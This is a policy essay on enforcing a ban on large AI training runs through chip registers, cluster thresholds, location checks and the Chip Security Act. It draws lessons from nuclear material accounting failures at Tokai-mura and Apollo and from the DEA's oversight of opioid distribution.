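The higher thresholds are less lax than the last column suggests, because they belong to rules with higher training limits. Miotti and Aguirre would both prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP. The American executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26, which would take a cluster at the 10^20 threshold about a month. If a country copied the American cluster threshold but banned training at 10^24, its register would miss many clusters capable of prohibited training.

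Converting a threshold in megawatts to a number of chips also requires an assumption about the power each chip uses. Koopmanschap and Barten assume 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so the 20-megawatt threshold in S. 4214 corresponds to 20,000 H100-equivalents and the 50-megawatt threshold in H.R. 9183 to 50,000. The earlier comparison of energy thresholds assumed 1.25 kilowatts and therefore gave lower chip counts. Sixteen H100s draw only 16 to 20 kilowatts, about the capacity expected of a single server rack in S. 4214.

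### Is sixteen too low?

Critics of the 16-chip line can argue that a limit of 64 would be safe and would spare many more people from registering. The largest training runs have used around 5×10^26 FLOP, and the resulting models have not caused a catastrophe. At half their 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take almost 2,000 years to match that much computation. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would still take about 50 years to produce an equivalent model.

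A higher threshold would mostly exempt people at universities and small companies. Scher and colleagues defend their threshold of 16 H100s by noting that this many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that very few individuals own so many. That answers the concern about hobbyists, but a biology department with three servers could still exceed the threshold. Under the draft, the department might have to move its chips into a larger data center and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way.

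The drafters' main reply is that the cluster threshold should be judged against the 10^24 FLOP training limit rather than today's largest models. They set that limit low to allow for better algorithms. A 64-chip threshold would be far too high to enforce it, because on their assumptions 64 chips could complete a prohibited run in six months, while 16 would take two years. Anyone who accepts the 10^24 limit should therefore accept a cluster threshold near 16 chips, so most of the dispute is about the training limit.

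A better objection is that officials cannot find clusters this small. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* limits itself to clusters of thousands of chips and suggests that hundreds of thousands may be more practical, partly because checking small-scale computing could intrude on weaker clusters and even consumer hardware.

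A registration duty can be useful where officials cannot search. If a tip leads inspectors to forty undeclared H100s, they can act on the missing registration without first proving what the chips were computing. A national law could also separate duties that MIRI's draft combines, requiring a short registration form above 16 chips but usage reports and routine inspections only for much larger clusters. That would answer most of the universities' complaint, though it would leave the smallest registered clusters largely unchecked. Scher and colleagues also consider a staged start, in which sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents would be declared and centralized in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty, but they warn that delay gives owners time to hide chips.

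### Moving the line

A limit in H100-equivalents goes out of date more slowly than one in megawatts, because a chip that is twice as fast counts twice as much. But computing power is getting cheaper. Rahman cites a 37% annual improvement in computing speed per dollar. If that continues, the computing power that cost $500,000 in 2025 will cost less than $200,000 in 2028, and many more ordinary buyers will exceed the limit.

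At the same time, the limit has to fall as algorithms improve if it is to give the same protection. At the threefold annual improvement mentioned earlier, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to a single H100 within about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to come down to eight, which would offset less than eight months of progress at that rate. If software improved by 50% a year, as Rahman assumes under a ban, the limit would reach one chip in nearly seven years. Lowering the limit can therefore offset better algorithms only for a limited time.

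*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP that is supposed to rise over time, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. This makes sense for a law that gives the newest models extra scrutiny. But a ban on reaching a dangerous level of ability needs a threshold that falls, because that level stays fixed while the computation needed to reach it shrinks.

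Someone must therefore have the power to change the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends that any compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. The European Union's AI Act allows updates to its training threshold but has no automatic formula, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes. MIRI's draft allows faster changes, since the head of its technical body could change the cluster size immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the draft's governing council approved it.

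A national law could give its regulator the same emergency power to lower the threshold, and leave permanent changes and any increase to the legislature. The regulator could then respond to a sudden advance without one official being able to change indefinitely who is breaking the law. Thirty days is probably too short for an emergency order, however. A university newly above the threshold needs time to learn of the change, count its chips and file. If it has 30 days to do so, the order could expire on the day the form is due.

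## Nuclear material accounts and drug registration as models

Once the law defines which clusters are covered, the regulator still has to detect when chips leave them. Two American agencies have faced the same problem for decades with other goods that people want to divert. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees uranium and plutonium in civilian hands, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) oversees prescription narcotics. Both require legitimate holders to keep records, and both have had serious failures. Nuclear accountants often could not measure their material accurately enough to tell theft from measurement error, while the DEA made poor use of data it already had.

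### How a nuclear plant keeps its books

The American rules cover special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and a licensee's duties begin at one gram. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material*, the licensee must record what it receives, holds, transfers and disposes of, including the location and identity of each quantity. It must also report any theft or loss within an hour of discovering it.

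When nuclear material moves between plants, the shipper must report the transfer by the close of business on the next working day, and the receiver must report it within ten days of delivery. The reports go to a national database that also covers imports and exports (Rubenstone, Tabatabai and Hembree, *Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System*). Because the two companies report separately, their records won't match if the shipper records sending a drum that the receiver doesn't record receiving.

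Transfer reports can't reveal a loss inside a plant. For that, the licensee has to measure what is actually there and compare it with the books:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give the amount that the plant should have, and the last is the amount that its staff find. Shipments include measured waste that leaves the plant. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of uranium-235, receives 60 and ships 50. It should have 210 kilograms, so if the staff find 208.5, the inventory difference is 1.5 kilograms. The next year's balance starts at 208.5 and doesn't include the earlier loss. Detecting a gradual loss therefore requires adding up the differences over many years.

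The duties increase with the danger of the material. Most holders of more than 350 grams must take a physical inventory at least once a year. A plant that handles more than about a kilogram of low-enriched uranium, weighted by enrichment, must also keep its accounting staff independent of production and have an independent assessment every two years. Holders of at least 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 2 kilograms of plutonium, file their balance reports twice a year. The NRC can also send special teams after a reported event. A chip law could likewise impose stricter duties where the danger is greater.

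### How much has to go missing before it matters

No plant's books balance perfectly, so inspectors need to know which differences are dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses two measures. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Conversion time is the time needed to turn the material into a bomb's metal parts if the necessary workshops already existed. The IAEA uses it to decide how quickly it needs to detect a diversion.

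| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These goals began as a compromise. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. The group also set goals for the probabilities of detecting a diversion and of raising a false alarm. These two goals conflict because an inspector who treats every small discrepancy as a theft will catch more thieves but also accuse many honest plants.

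Chips could have equivalents of both measures. A thousand H100s need twelve days for a prohibited run, which is close to the conversion time for plutonium metal. By that standard, an annual count and the 90-day update in MIRI's draft are both far too slow. (Neither the twelve days nor the IAEA's figures include the time needed to move the stolen chips or material.) But the significant quantity for chips would need frequent revision as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mostly on physics.

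### Tokai-mura and Apollo

The reprocessing plant at Tokai-mura in Japan extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plant had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium since 1977 than it should have, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The gap was only about 3% of the 6,890 kilograms extracted, but Dawn reported that it was enough for 25 bombs.

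By April the government had cut the figure to 59 kilograms, which is still more than seven significant quantities. It had traced 106 kilograms to liquid waste, attributed 29 to radioactive decay, and concluded that another 12 had probably stuck to discarded fuel tubes, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Officials blamed part of the discrepancy on the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium the used fuel had contained.

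The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. But according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency's own samples of the plant's liquid waste had not matched the operator's declarations, and it had given those results to the Japanese authorities in 1998, about five years before the public announcement.

Tokai-mura had an earlier gap too. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* (1994) reports that in May 1994 an American campaign group asked the State Department to seek the closure of a fuel plant there because 70 kilograms of plutonium was unaccounted for. Japanese officials then confirmed that the plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) quotes a spokesman as saying, "We never expected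 so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line."

The explanation may well be true in both cases, but a clever thief would want the accounts to look exactly like this. The IAEA lists hiding a theft within "material unaccounted for" as a standard method of concealment. If a plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits an earlier analysis which found that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants.

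The case of Apollo, Pennsylvania, is worse, because nobody has established what happened. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made reactor fuel there from highly enriched uranium, some of it leased from the government's Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A routine inventory in early 1965 showed a shortage. According to Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair*, the AEC concluded a year later that 178 kilograms of uranium-235 had gone missing since the plant opened. It could attribute about 84 kilograms to known kinds of processing loss but could not explain the other 93.8 kilograms, nearly four significant quantities.

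The total reached 269 kilograms within three years. When a later owner was closing the plant, the NRC expected that 337 kilograms would remain unaccounted for. Other plants besides Apollo also had poor accounts. History News Network's *Did Israel steal uranium from a town in Pennsylvania in the 1960s?* reports an apparent loss of 995 kilograms of uranium at 20 American commercial sites between 1952 and 1968.

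Some investigators believed that the Apollo uranium had gone to Israel's weapons program. Mattson considers the declassified evidence for this strong but not conclusive. The Justice Department chose not to prosecute the company's president, and a secret review for Congress in 1978 did not resolve the matter, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010).

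The officials' reaction is the most useful part of the story for a chip regulator. The AEC's staff told its commissioners in 1966 that the accounting system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might therefore miss deliberate, systematic theft. NUMEC paid for the missing uranium, which made the loss look like a commercial matter. The AEC said it had found no evidence of theft, but Mattson finds no sign that anyone had looked for any when the shortage came to light. The FBI interviewed NUMEC's president that June but did not ask about the missing material.

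Auditors calculated in 1967 that the losses came to about 1.2% of the uranium the plant had received. If an operator with 50,000 H100s lost the same share, the 600 missing chips could complete a prohibited run in under three weeks, even though a company might reasonably write off that proportion of its stock.

### Why chips are easier to count than plutonium

The worst discrepancies in nuclear accounts arise with bulk material, the powders, liquids and scraps inside a processing plant. Staff have to weigh it, sample it and estimate what has stuck to the pipes, and every step adds error. A plant can also appear to have gained material. CNIC's *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005* shows the Tokai reprocessing plant with 0.6 kilograms more plutonium than it should have had.

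American law allows a margin of error in nuclear material accounts. For low-enriched uranium, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a plant to keep twice the standard error of its inventory difference below 9 kilograms of uranium-235 or 0.25% of the active inventory, whichever is larger. The plant must resolve any difference that fails a statistical test, or report that it cannot. The test must have a 90% chance of detecting the loss of an amount that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets for each site.

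Sealed items are much simpler to account for. The regulations define an item as a discrete quantity or container of material with its own identity and a recorded content. If a container's seal is intact, the plant only has to confirm at each inventory that the container is present, without measuring the uranium again. A fuel plant must be able to locate most such items and must store them so that it would detect the removal of a substantial amount.

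Chips resemble these sealed items. They come in whole numbers and usually have serial numbers, none of their material is lost to evaporation or left behind in pipes, and nobody can divert 1% of each of a thousand H100s. The inventory difference should therefore be zero. If the books list 10,000 chips and a physical count gives 9,988, measurement error cannot explain the gap, so either twelve chips are missing or somebody has made a clerical mistake.

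This removes the excuse that made Tokai-mura and Apollo so hard to judge, but operators could still cheat. The IAEA also warns that they may replace missing items with dummies, borrow material from another site during an inspection, or falsify their records. All three methods would work with chips. A dead circuit board with a copied label can fill a server slot, and a truck can carry the same 200 chips to two data centers in a week. Comparing serial numbers from both sites would expose the borrowing if the labels are genuine.

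### The paper trail of a pill

Drug law tracks a product through many more parties. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 created a closed system of distribution, according to the Justice Department inspector general's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). Importers, manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacies and doctors who handle controlled drugs must register with the DEA, and any transaction outside the system counts as diversion. The system has about 1.7 million registrants.

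The act divides drugs into five schedules, with the most tightly controlled in Schedules I and II. Oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller, is in Schedule II, so a bottle of it leaves a long trail:

1. The DEA sets an annual quota for the country's total production and divides it among manufacturers.
2. A wholesaler or pharmacy that wants to buy must use an official order form, on paper or its electronic equivalent. The DEA issues these forms only to registrants, and the supplier may not ship without one.
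3. Manufacturers and wholesalers report their stocks, purchases and sales to a database called ARCOS (the Automated Reports and Consolidated Orders System), some every month and others every quarter.
4. If an order is unusually large or frequent, or departs from the customer's normal pattern, the seller must report it to the DEA as suspicious.
5. Registrants that keep stocks must count them at least every two years, and must report a theft or significant loss within one business day of discovering it.

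ARCOS collects reports from only about 1,100 manufacturers and wholesalers, whose sales figures show how much each pharmacy and hospital they supply has bought. But it does not cover prescriptions, which are recorded in state-run databases. Some states limit or forbid access by federal investigators.

The act also lets DEA investigators inspect the premises. Without the owner's consent, they normally need an administrative inspection warrant from a judge. The judge need only find that a valid public interest in enforcing the act justifies inspecting that place, so investigators don't have to show evidence of a crime. They must serve the warrant during business hours and within ten days, and they may not inspect financial or pricing data without the owner's written consent. Congress could copy most of this for data centers, where inspectors would also need to see the stock without learning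 the owner's prices.

### What the DEA did with its data

The Washington Post and the owner of the Charleston Gazette-Mail, a West Virginia newspaper, went to court for the ARCOS records and won the release of a large part of them in 2019. According to the Post's analysis, drug companies distributed 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in the United States from 2006 through 2012, and the annual number rose by about half over that period. The Gazette-Mail had reported in 2016 that wholesalers sent nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills in two years to a single pharmacy in Kermit, a town of about 400 people.

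The DEA could have identified Kermit from those records with simple arithmetic, but instead it kept raising the production quota. DOJ OIG found that the limit for oxycodone rose from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013, and that the DEA made no large cut until 2017. Deaths from opioid overdoses rose from about 3 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 15 in 2017, although heroin and illegal fentanyl accounted for many of the later deaths.

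The data were slow to arrive and incomplete. Because some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, investigators often waited a year for a complete set. An official told DOJ OIG that he could not assemble leads from the 2017 data until sometime in 2018. ARCOS also left out nine opioid compounds, including the painkiller tramadol, because the DEA had judged them less dangerous when it designed the system in the 1970s.

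The suspicious-order reports were in a far worse state. The DEA built a central database for them in 2008, but most companies sent their reports to local field offices, as the regulation required, and those offices never uploaded them. The database held reports from eight of the about 1,400 companies required to report. When the inspector general asked for the field offices' reports, the DEA could not find them.

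Registration itself involved little screening. The DEA rarely investigated doctors or pharmacists before registering them, and relied on applicants to disclose their own criminal records. A company that lost its registration could apply for a new one the next day. One manager told the inspector general that a corporation could buy a company that owned a pharmacy, take over its registration and order as much oxycodone as it wanted without the DEA reviewing the buyer. A chip register would have the same weakness if registrations transferred automatically when a company was sold.

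Enforcement was slow even where the DEA had a case. Its headquarters gave field offices so many routine inspections that they had little time for registrants they suspected. From 2013, the DEA rarely used its strongest tool, an order that suspends a registration immediately. Under the ordinary procedure, a registrant may keep trading until the head of the DEA makes a final decision. Between 2010 and 2017, that decision came an average of nearly ten months after a judge's recommendation.

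The Masters Pharmaceutical case shows how long this could take. Masters, an Ohio wholesaler, had a computer system that held back unusual orders, but its staff released, reduced or deleted many of them without properly investigating them or telling the DEA. The DEA began proceedings in 2013 and revoked the company's registration in 2015. In June 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision. It accepted that an order can be suspicious because of its size, frequency or pattern, even without proof that the drugs reached the black market. A wholesaler must report such an order unless it investigates and dispels the suspicion.

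That rule would be valuable in a chip law because it would let a regulator punish a seller for ignoring an obvious warning without first finding the chips. But the court ruled in Masters four years after the case began, and in that time a thousand H100s could have finished more than a hundred prohibited runs.

The DEA did bring civil and administrative cases against more than a dozen distributors in the decade from 2006, according to the Press Herald, but federal prosecutors did not file the first criminal charges against such companies until 2019. ARCOS helped the cities and counties that sued the drug industry reconstruct who had sold what to whom. So the register worked reasonably well as a historical record. A training ban needs more than that, because finding out years later who trained a dangerous model would not undo the training.

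How closely a regulator can check registrants also depends on how many there are. The official who oversaw part of the DEA's registration process said that, with 1.7 million registrants, the agency had no way of knowing whether applicants were lying unless it already had disqualifying information. The NRC has far fewer licensees and can approve a detailed accounting plan for each major plant. A chip register that starts at 16 H100s would put the regulator closer to the DEA's position, while one that starts at 10,000 would put it closer to the NRC's.

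### Where chips differ from both

Drug regulators mostly track the flow of pills from factory to patient, because a pill is gone once someone swallows it. Chips are still there after a training run, so a regulator can ask to see the same chip every year, but losses also accumulate. If 20 chips go missing every month, they could form a cluster of 240 working chips after a year.

Chips also carry no trace of how their owners used them, whereas uranium often does. Laboratories can measure enrichment, and American enrichment plants must have a program, independent of production, to detect uranium enriched beyond the permitted level. In the Apollo affair, Mattson reports, a former AEC chairman wrote in his diary that the CIA had found uranium traceable to the United States near Israel's reactor at Dimona. If so, investigators learned more from a physical sample than from years of bookkeeping.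 Inspectors can't take such a sample from an H100, so chip accounts can catch theft but not misuse by the owner, which is probably the more likely offense at a large AI company.

Unlike uranium-235, which barely decays over centuries, AI chips lose value within a few years. Owners resell or scrap them, often in large batches, and have less and less reason to do the paperwork for each batch carefully. An owner will search for a missing $250,000 server when it is new, but perhaps not once its resale value has fallen to $20,000, even though it can still do as many calculations per second.

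The hardest difference to overcome is that a chip register would have to start with millions of chips already in circulation. The inventory equation requires an opening stock. The AEC owned the uranium it leased to NUMEC, so it knew how much it had handed over. Congress faced the problem with drugs, and it required registrants to take a first inventory on May 1, 1971. But any pills people hid that day were used or out of date within a few years, so mistakes in the first count soon stopped mattering. Chips left out of a first count would remain useful for longer.

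The IAEA faced a similar problem. Its inspectors used to concentrate on checking whether states' declarations of nuclear material were correct. In the early 1990s, it learned of undeclared material at undeclared sites in countries it was already inspecting. According to the IAEA, this led it to examine whether declarations were also complete, and in 1997 to adopt a model protocol that gives it more information and wider access. Accurate accounts at a declared site don't rule out a second stock elsewhere. A chip regulator would face this problem from the start, whereas the IAEA had been inspecting for decades before it had to confront it.

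## How a chip register is built and kept accurate

A regulator can start recording new chips on the day the law takes effect, using methods borrowed from nuclear and drug regulation. Counting the chips already sold is harder, because the thousands of owners never had to report their purchases.

### From factory to scrap

Each entry in the register needs a unique chip identifier. The simplest is the serial number that the manufacturer gives each board. An inspector can read it in seconds, but someone evading the rules can copy the label just as easily.

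A cryptographic identity is much harder to copy. The manufacturer puts a secret number, the private key, inside the chip and gives the regulator a matching public key. To check the chip, the regulator's computer sends it a random number. The chip signs that number with its private key, and the regulator uses the public key to confirm the signature. Replaying an old signature doesn't work because every check uses a new number.

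An attacker with good equipment might still extract a key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that such hardware doesn't have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves evidence. That standard seems right for a register, because an inspector who finds a damaged chip can investigate its owner.

The nuclear and drug rules suggest who should report each event in a chip's life:

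| Event | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer, with the factory's totals as a check | Serial number, model and public key |
| First sale or resale | Seller and buyer, separately | Both names, date, serial numbers and delivery address |
| Import | Importer | Serial numbers, with the customs entry |
| Installation | Site operator | Building, server and network connections |
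| Lease of the hardware | Owner and site operator | Who owns the chips and who has physical control |
| Repair | Site operator and repairer | Serial numbers removed and serial numbers installed |
| Destruction | Owner and recycler, separately | Serial numbers, date and method |

Repairs will probably be the largest source of honest mistakes in the register. When a technician replaces a failed chip, the total stays the same but the list becomes wrong, and the failed chip may later be repaired and put into a different server. An operator that reports only totals could have figures that match exactly and still be unable to say which chips it holds.

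Leases create a different problem. A finance company may own 5,000 chips that none of its staff have ever seen, so its report of their location is hearsay. The main duty should fall on whoever has physical control, with the owner confirming the numbers. (Renting computing time over the internet is another matter, since the chips stay where they are.)

### The first census

The best starting point is the chip designers' sales records. A handful of companies can list most of the AI chips ever sold and the first buyer of each. But that buyer is often a server maker or distributor, so the regulator has to follow the invoices from buyer to buyer until it reaches someone with a data center.

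Customs records can fill some of the gaps, because most AI chips come from Taiwan and cross a border before reaching an American data center. But customs categories mix AI servers with other computers, and an entry typically gives value and weight but no serial numbers, so the records are better for finding importers unknown to the regulator than for counting chips.

Owners then declare what they hold on a single fixed date, and the regulator compares the declarations with the sales records. Suppose designers sold a million chips into the country, owners have since exported or scrapped 40,000, and the declarations list 930,000. That leaves 30,000 chips unexplained. The regulator can't tell from the totals whether they belong to 2,000 small companies with 15 chips each, none of which has to register under a 16-chip threshold, or make up one hidden cluster that could complete a prohibited run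 in about nine hours.

Sellers could resolve much of this by reporting every sale, including sales to buyers with too few chips to register. The earlier draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies asks states only for a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, because its drafters expect few loose chips to remain once states have cataloged the clusters, and they count on whistleblowers to report new ones. They may be right, but nobody can know before the census. Sellers already keep invoices, so requiring them to report those invoices would be an easy precaution.

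The regulator can also estimate how many chips the census missed. Its inspectors collect a sample of chips from a source other than the declarations, such as repair workshops, and look up each one. If R is the number of registered chips, n the size of the sample and m the number in the sample that the register lists, the estimated total is:

N ≈ R × n / m

With 930,000 chips registered and 980 of 1,000 sampled chips matching the register, the estimated total is about 949,000, so about 19,000 are unregistered. This estimate is accurate only if unregistered chips are as likely to be sampled as registered ones. An owner who hides chips from the census will probably keep them away from repair workshops too, so the true number of unregistered chips is likely to be higher.

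Some owners will have bought their chips from smugglers or through false paperwork, so an honest declaration would incriminate them. A short amnesty would help. Anyone who declared by the deadline would escape punishment for how they got the chips, and anyone who held an undeclared covered cluster afterwards would commit an offense. Some smugglers would go unpunished, but for a training ban, knowing where the chips are now matters more than knowing who broke an export rule in the past. A long amnesty would give dishonest owners time to hide their chips, so the law should also forbid moving chips without permission until the census closes.

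MIRI's drafts go further and would move small clusters into monitored facilities, while large data centers could stay where they are. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that states could locate the large sites within days or weeks, but that moving chips might take longer because the receiving facilities may need more capacity. Moving the chips would leave regulators with fewer sites to inspect. If 3,000 organizations each have 40 chips, inspectors have 3,000 addresses to visit, whereas the same 120,000 chips would fit in one large data center. A purely national law could require the move only for owners who fail an inspection, so a biology department with three servers could keep them on site if it passed.

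A good census would also make later technical controls easier to introduce. The drafters think that states already tracking existing chips could fit them with secure monitoring within one to two years of the technology becoming available.

### A hundred and twenty missing chips

If a company starts the quarter with 40,000 H100s, receives 6,000 and ships 1,500, it should have 44,500 by the inventory equation used for uranium. If its staff count only 44,380, 120 are missing.

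That is 0.27% of the stock, which an ordinary auditor might ignore. But 120 H100s could supply seven sites of 16 chips, each too small to require registration. If the 120 chips were networked in one place and each ran at the 10^15 FLOP per second that Scher and colleagues assume, they would finish a prohibited run in about 96 days.

The regulator's next steps might be:

1. Get the serial numbers. A net shortage of 120 could conceal 150 missing chips and 30 that the company never declared.
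2. Look for a pattern. If the missing numbers make up 15 complete eight-chip servers, someone has probably moved or sold the servers. Scattered single chips suggest repairs that nobody recorded.
3. Compare the other parties' reports. If the buyer of the 1,500 chips reports receiving 1,620, the error is in the shipping records.
4. Flag whatever is still missing, so that any repairer, buyer or recycler who meets one of those serial numbers has to report it.
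5. Send inspectors to recount the site, and look at the company's earlier shortages. A company that has lost 40 chips in each of the last five quarters needs a different conversation from one with a single bad count.

All of this has to happen quickly, because chips that left the day after one quarterly count would be close to finishing a training run by the next. The regulator needs to hear about transfers within a day or so, as nuclear regulators do, and use the physical count to check those reports.

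### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification could warn the regulator between counts. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. A round trip of one millisecond places the chip within about 100 kilometers of the server, and a round trip of ten milliseconds places it within about 1,000. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. With several landmark servers, each limit is the radius of a circle around one server, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

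The method is hard to fool into placing an exported chip closer than it is. Someone can delay the chip's reply to make it seem farther away, but can't make the signal arrive early. A chip moved from Ohio to China would need about 100 milliseconds to answer a server in Ohio. However, the check locates the chip's private key, not the chip itself, so someone who extracts the key can leave a cheap computer in Ohio to answer in the chip's place.

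Signal delay is much less useful inside one country. Moving a chip to a warehouse 20 kilometers away changes the round trip by at most about 0.2 milliseconds, which ordinary network variation can hide. For a domestic training ban, a chip that stops responding is a more useful warning sign, although it may just be broken, switched off or in a data center that its owner keeps off the internet for security.

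Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it uses open-source software on the customer's server to collect data from the chips and send it to an Nvidia cloud service. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the tool uses communication delay and other server data to check whether chips are at authorized sites. It covers more than 100,000 chips, probably less than 1% of the world's stock.

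Older chips are harder to verify. The tool supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but TecnoAndroid reports cryptographic proof of identity only for the last two. The H100, the reference chip for nearly every proposal so far, is a Hopper chip and therefore lacks the strongest check. The even older A100 is not among the supported chips. For these older chips, the regulator would have to rely mainly on serial numbers and physical counts.

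On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install the tool. Nvidia also promised physical checks after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no penalties for refusing. A regulator should run its own landmark servers, because a company that profits from selling chips has little reason to look hard for customers who misuse them.

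### Registry proposals and the Chip Security Act

The idea of a chip registry came from export control. In 2023, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed one in a working paper on smuggling for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They wanted the Commerce Department to record who held exported AI chips and to inspect random samples of them. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, applied the idea domestically in a 2024 model bill, which would have required people who traded high-performance AI chips to report their transactions to a new federal agency. The bill never became law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes a later international plan, the "Global Compute Pause Button", that combines chip registries with technical caps on FLOP.

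The Chip Security Act has got much further. Introduced in May 2025, it passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page. A detailed later text is the one that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defense bill in June. Its main terms are:

- Within a year, the Commerce Department must require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips that anyone exports or transfers abroad.
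- The mechanism can be a periodic audit or inventory on site, a periodic statement from a reliable company that it still has all its chips, a location check by signal delay, or another method that the department considers good enough.
- The department may keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end-user, and may demand the information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or distributes the chips.
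- Nothing in the act directs the department to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

The third term amounts to a chip register, but it's optional. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that it should be compulsory because the records could later help to verify a treaty. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, also points out that the 2025 version gave the department 180 days instead of a year, and that "periodic" audits let a cheat prepare. Both criticisms seem fair, the second because a chip smuggler who knows the audit date can borrow whatever the auditor expects to see.

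The act has a bigger gap for a domestic ban, because it does not cover chips in the United States. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* says the country controls 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the exemption probably leaves out most of the relevant hardware. Congress would need a separate statute to cover it, but that statute could use the same chip identities and landmark servers, which would also work domestically.

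The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him the company could do the tracking. This is one supporter's account of a private conversation, and Nvidia did not confirm it. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require foreign customers to use its own tracking tool makes the account easier to believe.

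By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the act in the annual defense bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3, and that the act had changed little. Leaders had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the bill. It will probably do so, since it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

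### Ways around the register

Export controls rely on sellers and customers, and a lot of hardware can escape them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on December 1, 2026, that some of the company's chips had ended up there, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

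If the United States banned large training runs, people could also smuggle chips into the country without an import record, or an owner could report an export and keep the chips. False exports are easier to catch, because a foreign buyer should be able to show the chips to an auditor. To catch unrecorded imports, the regulator would depend on repairers, sellers of spare parts and the search for undeclared sites.

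An owner could also report chips as scrap and secretly sell them. This is easiest with old chips, because discarding them raises little suspicion. The law should require a licensed recycler to confirm the serial numbers separately and destroy the processor itself, and inspectors should make unannounced visits to watch some batches. A bribed recycler could still defeat these checks, but the regulator can compare each recycler's reported volume with the scrap it sells on, and can look closely at owners whose chips seem to fail unusually early.

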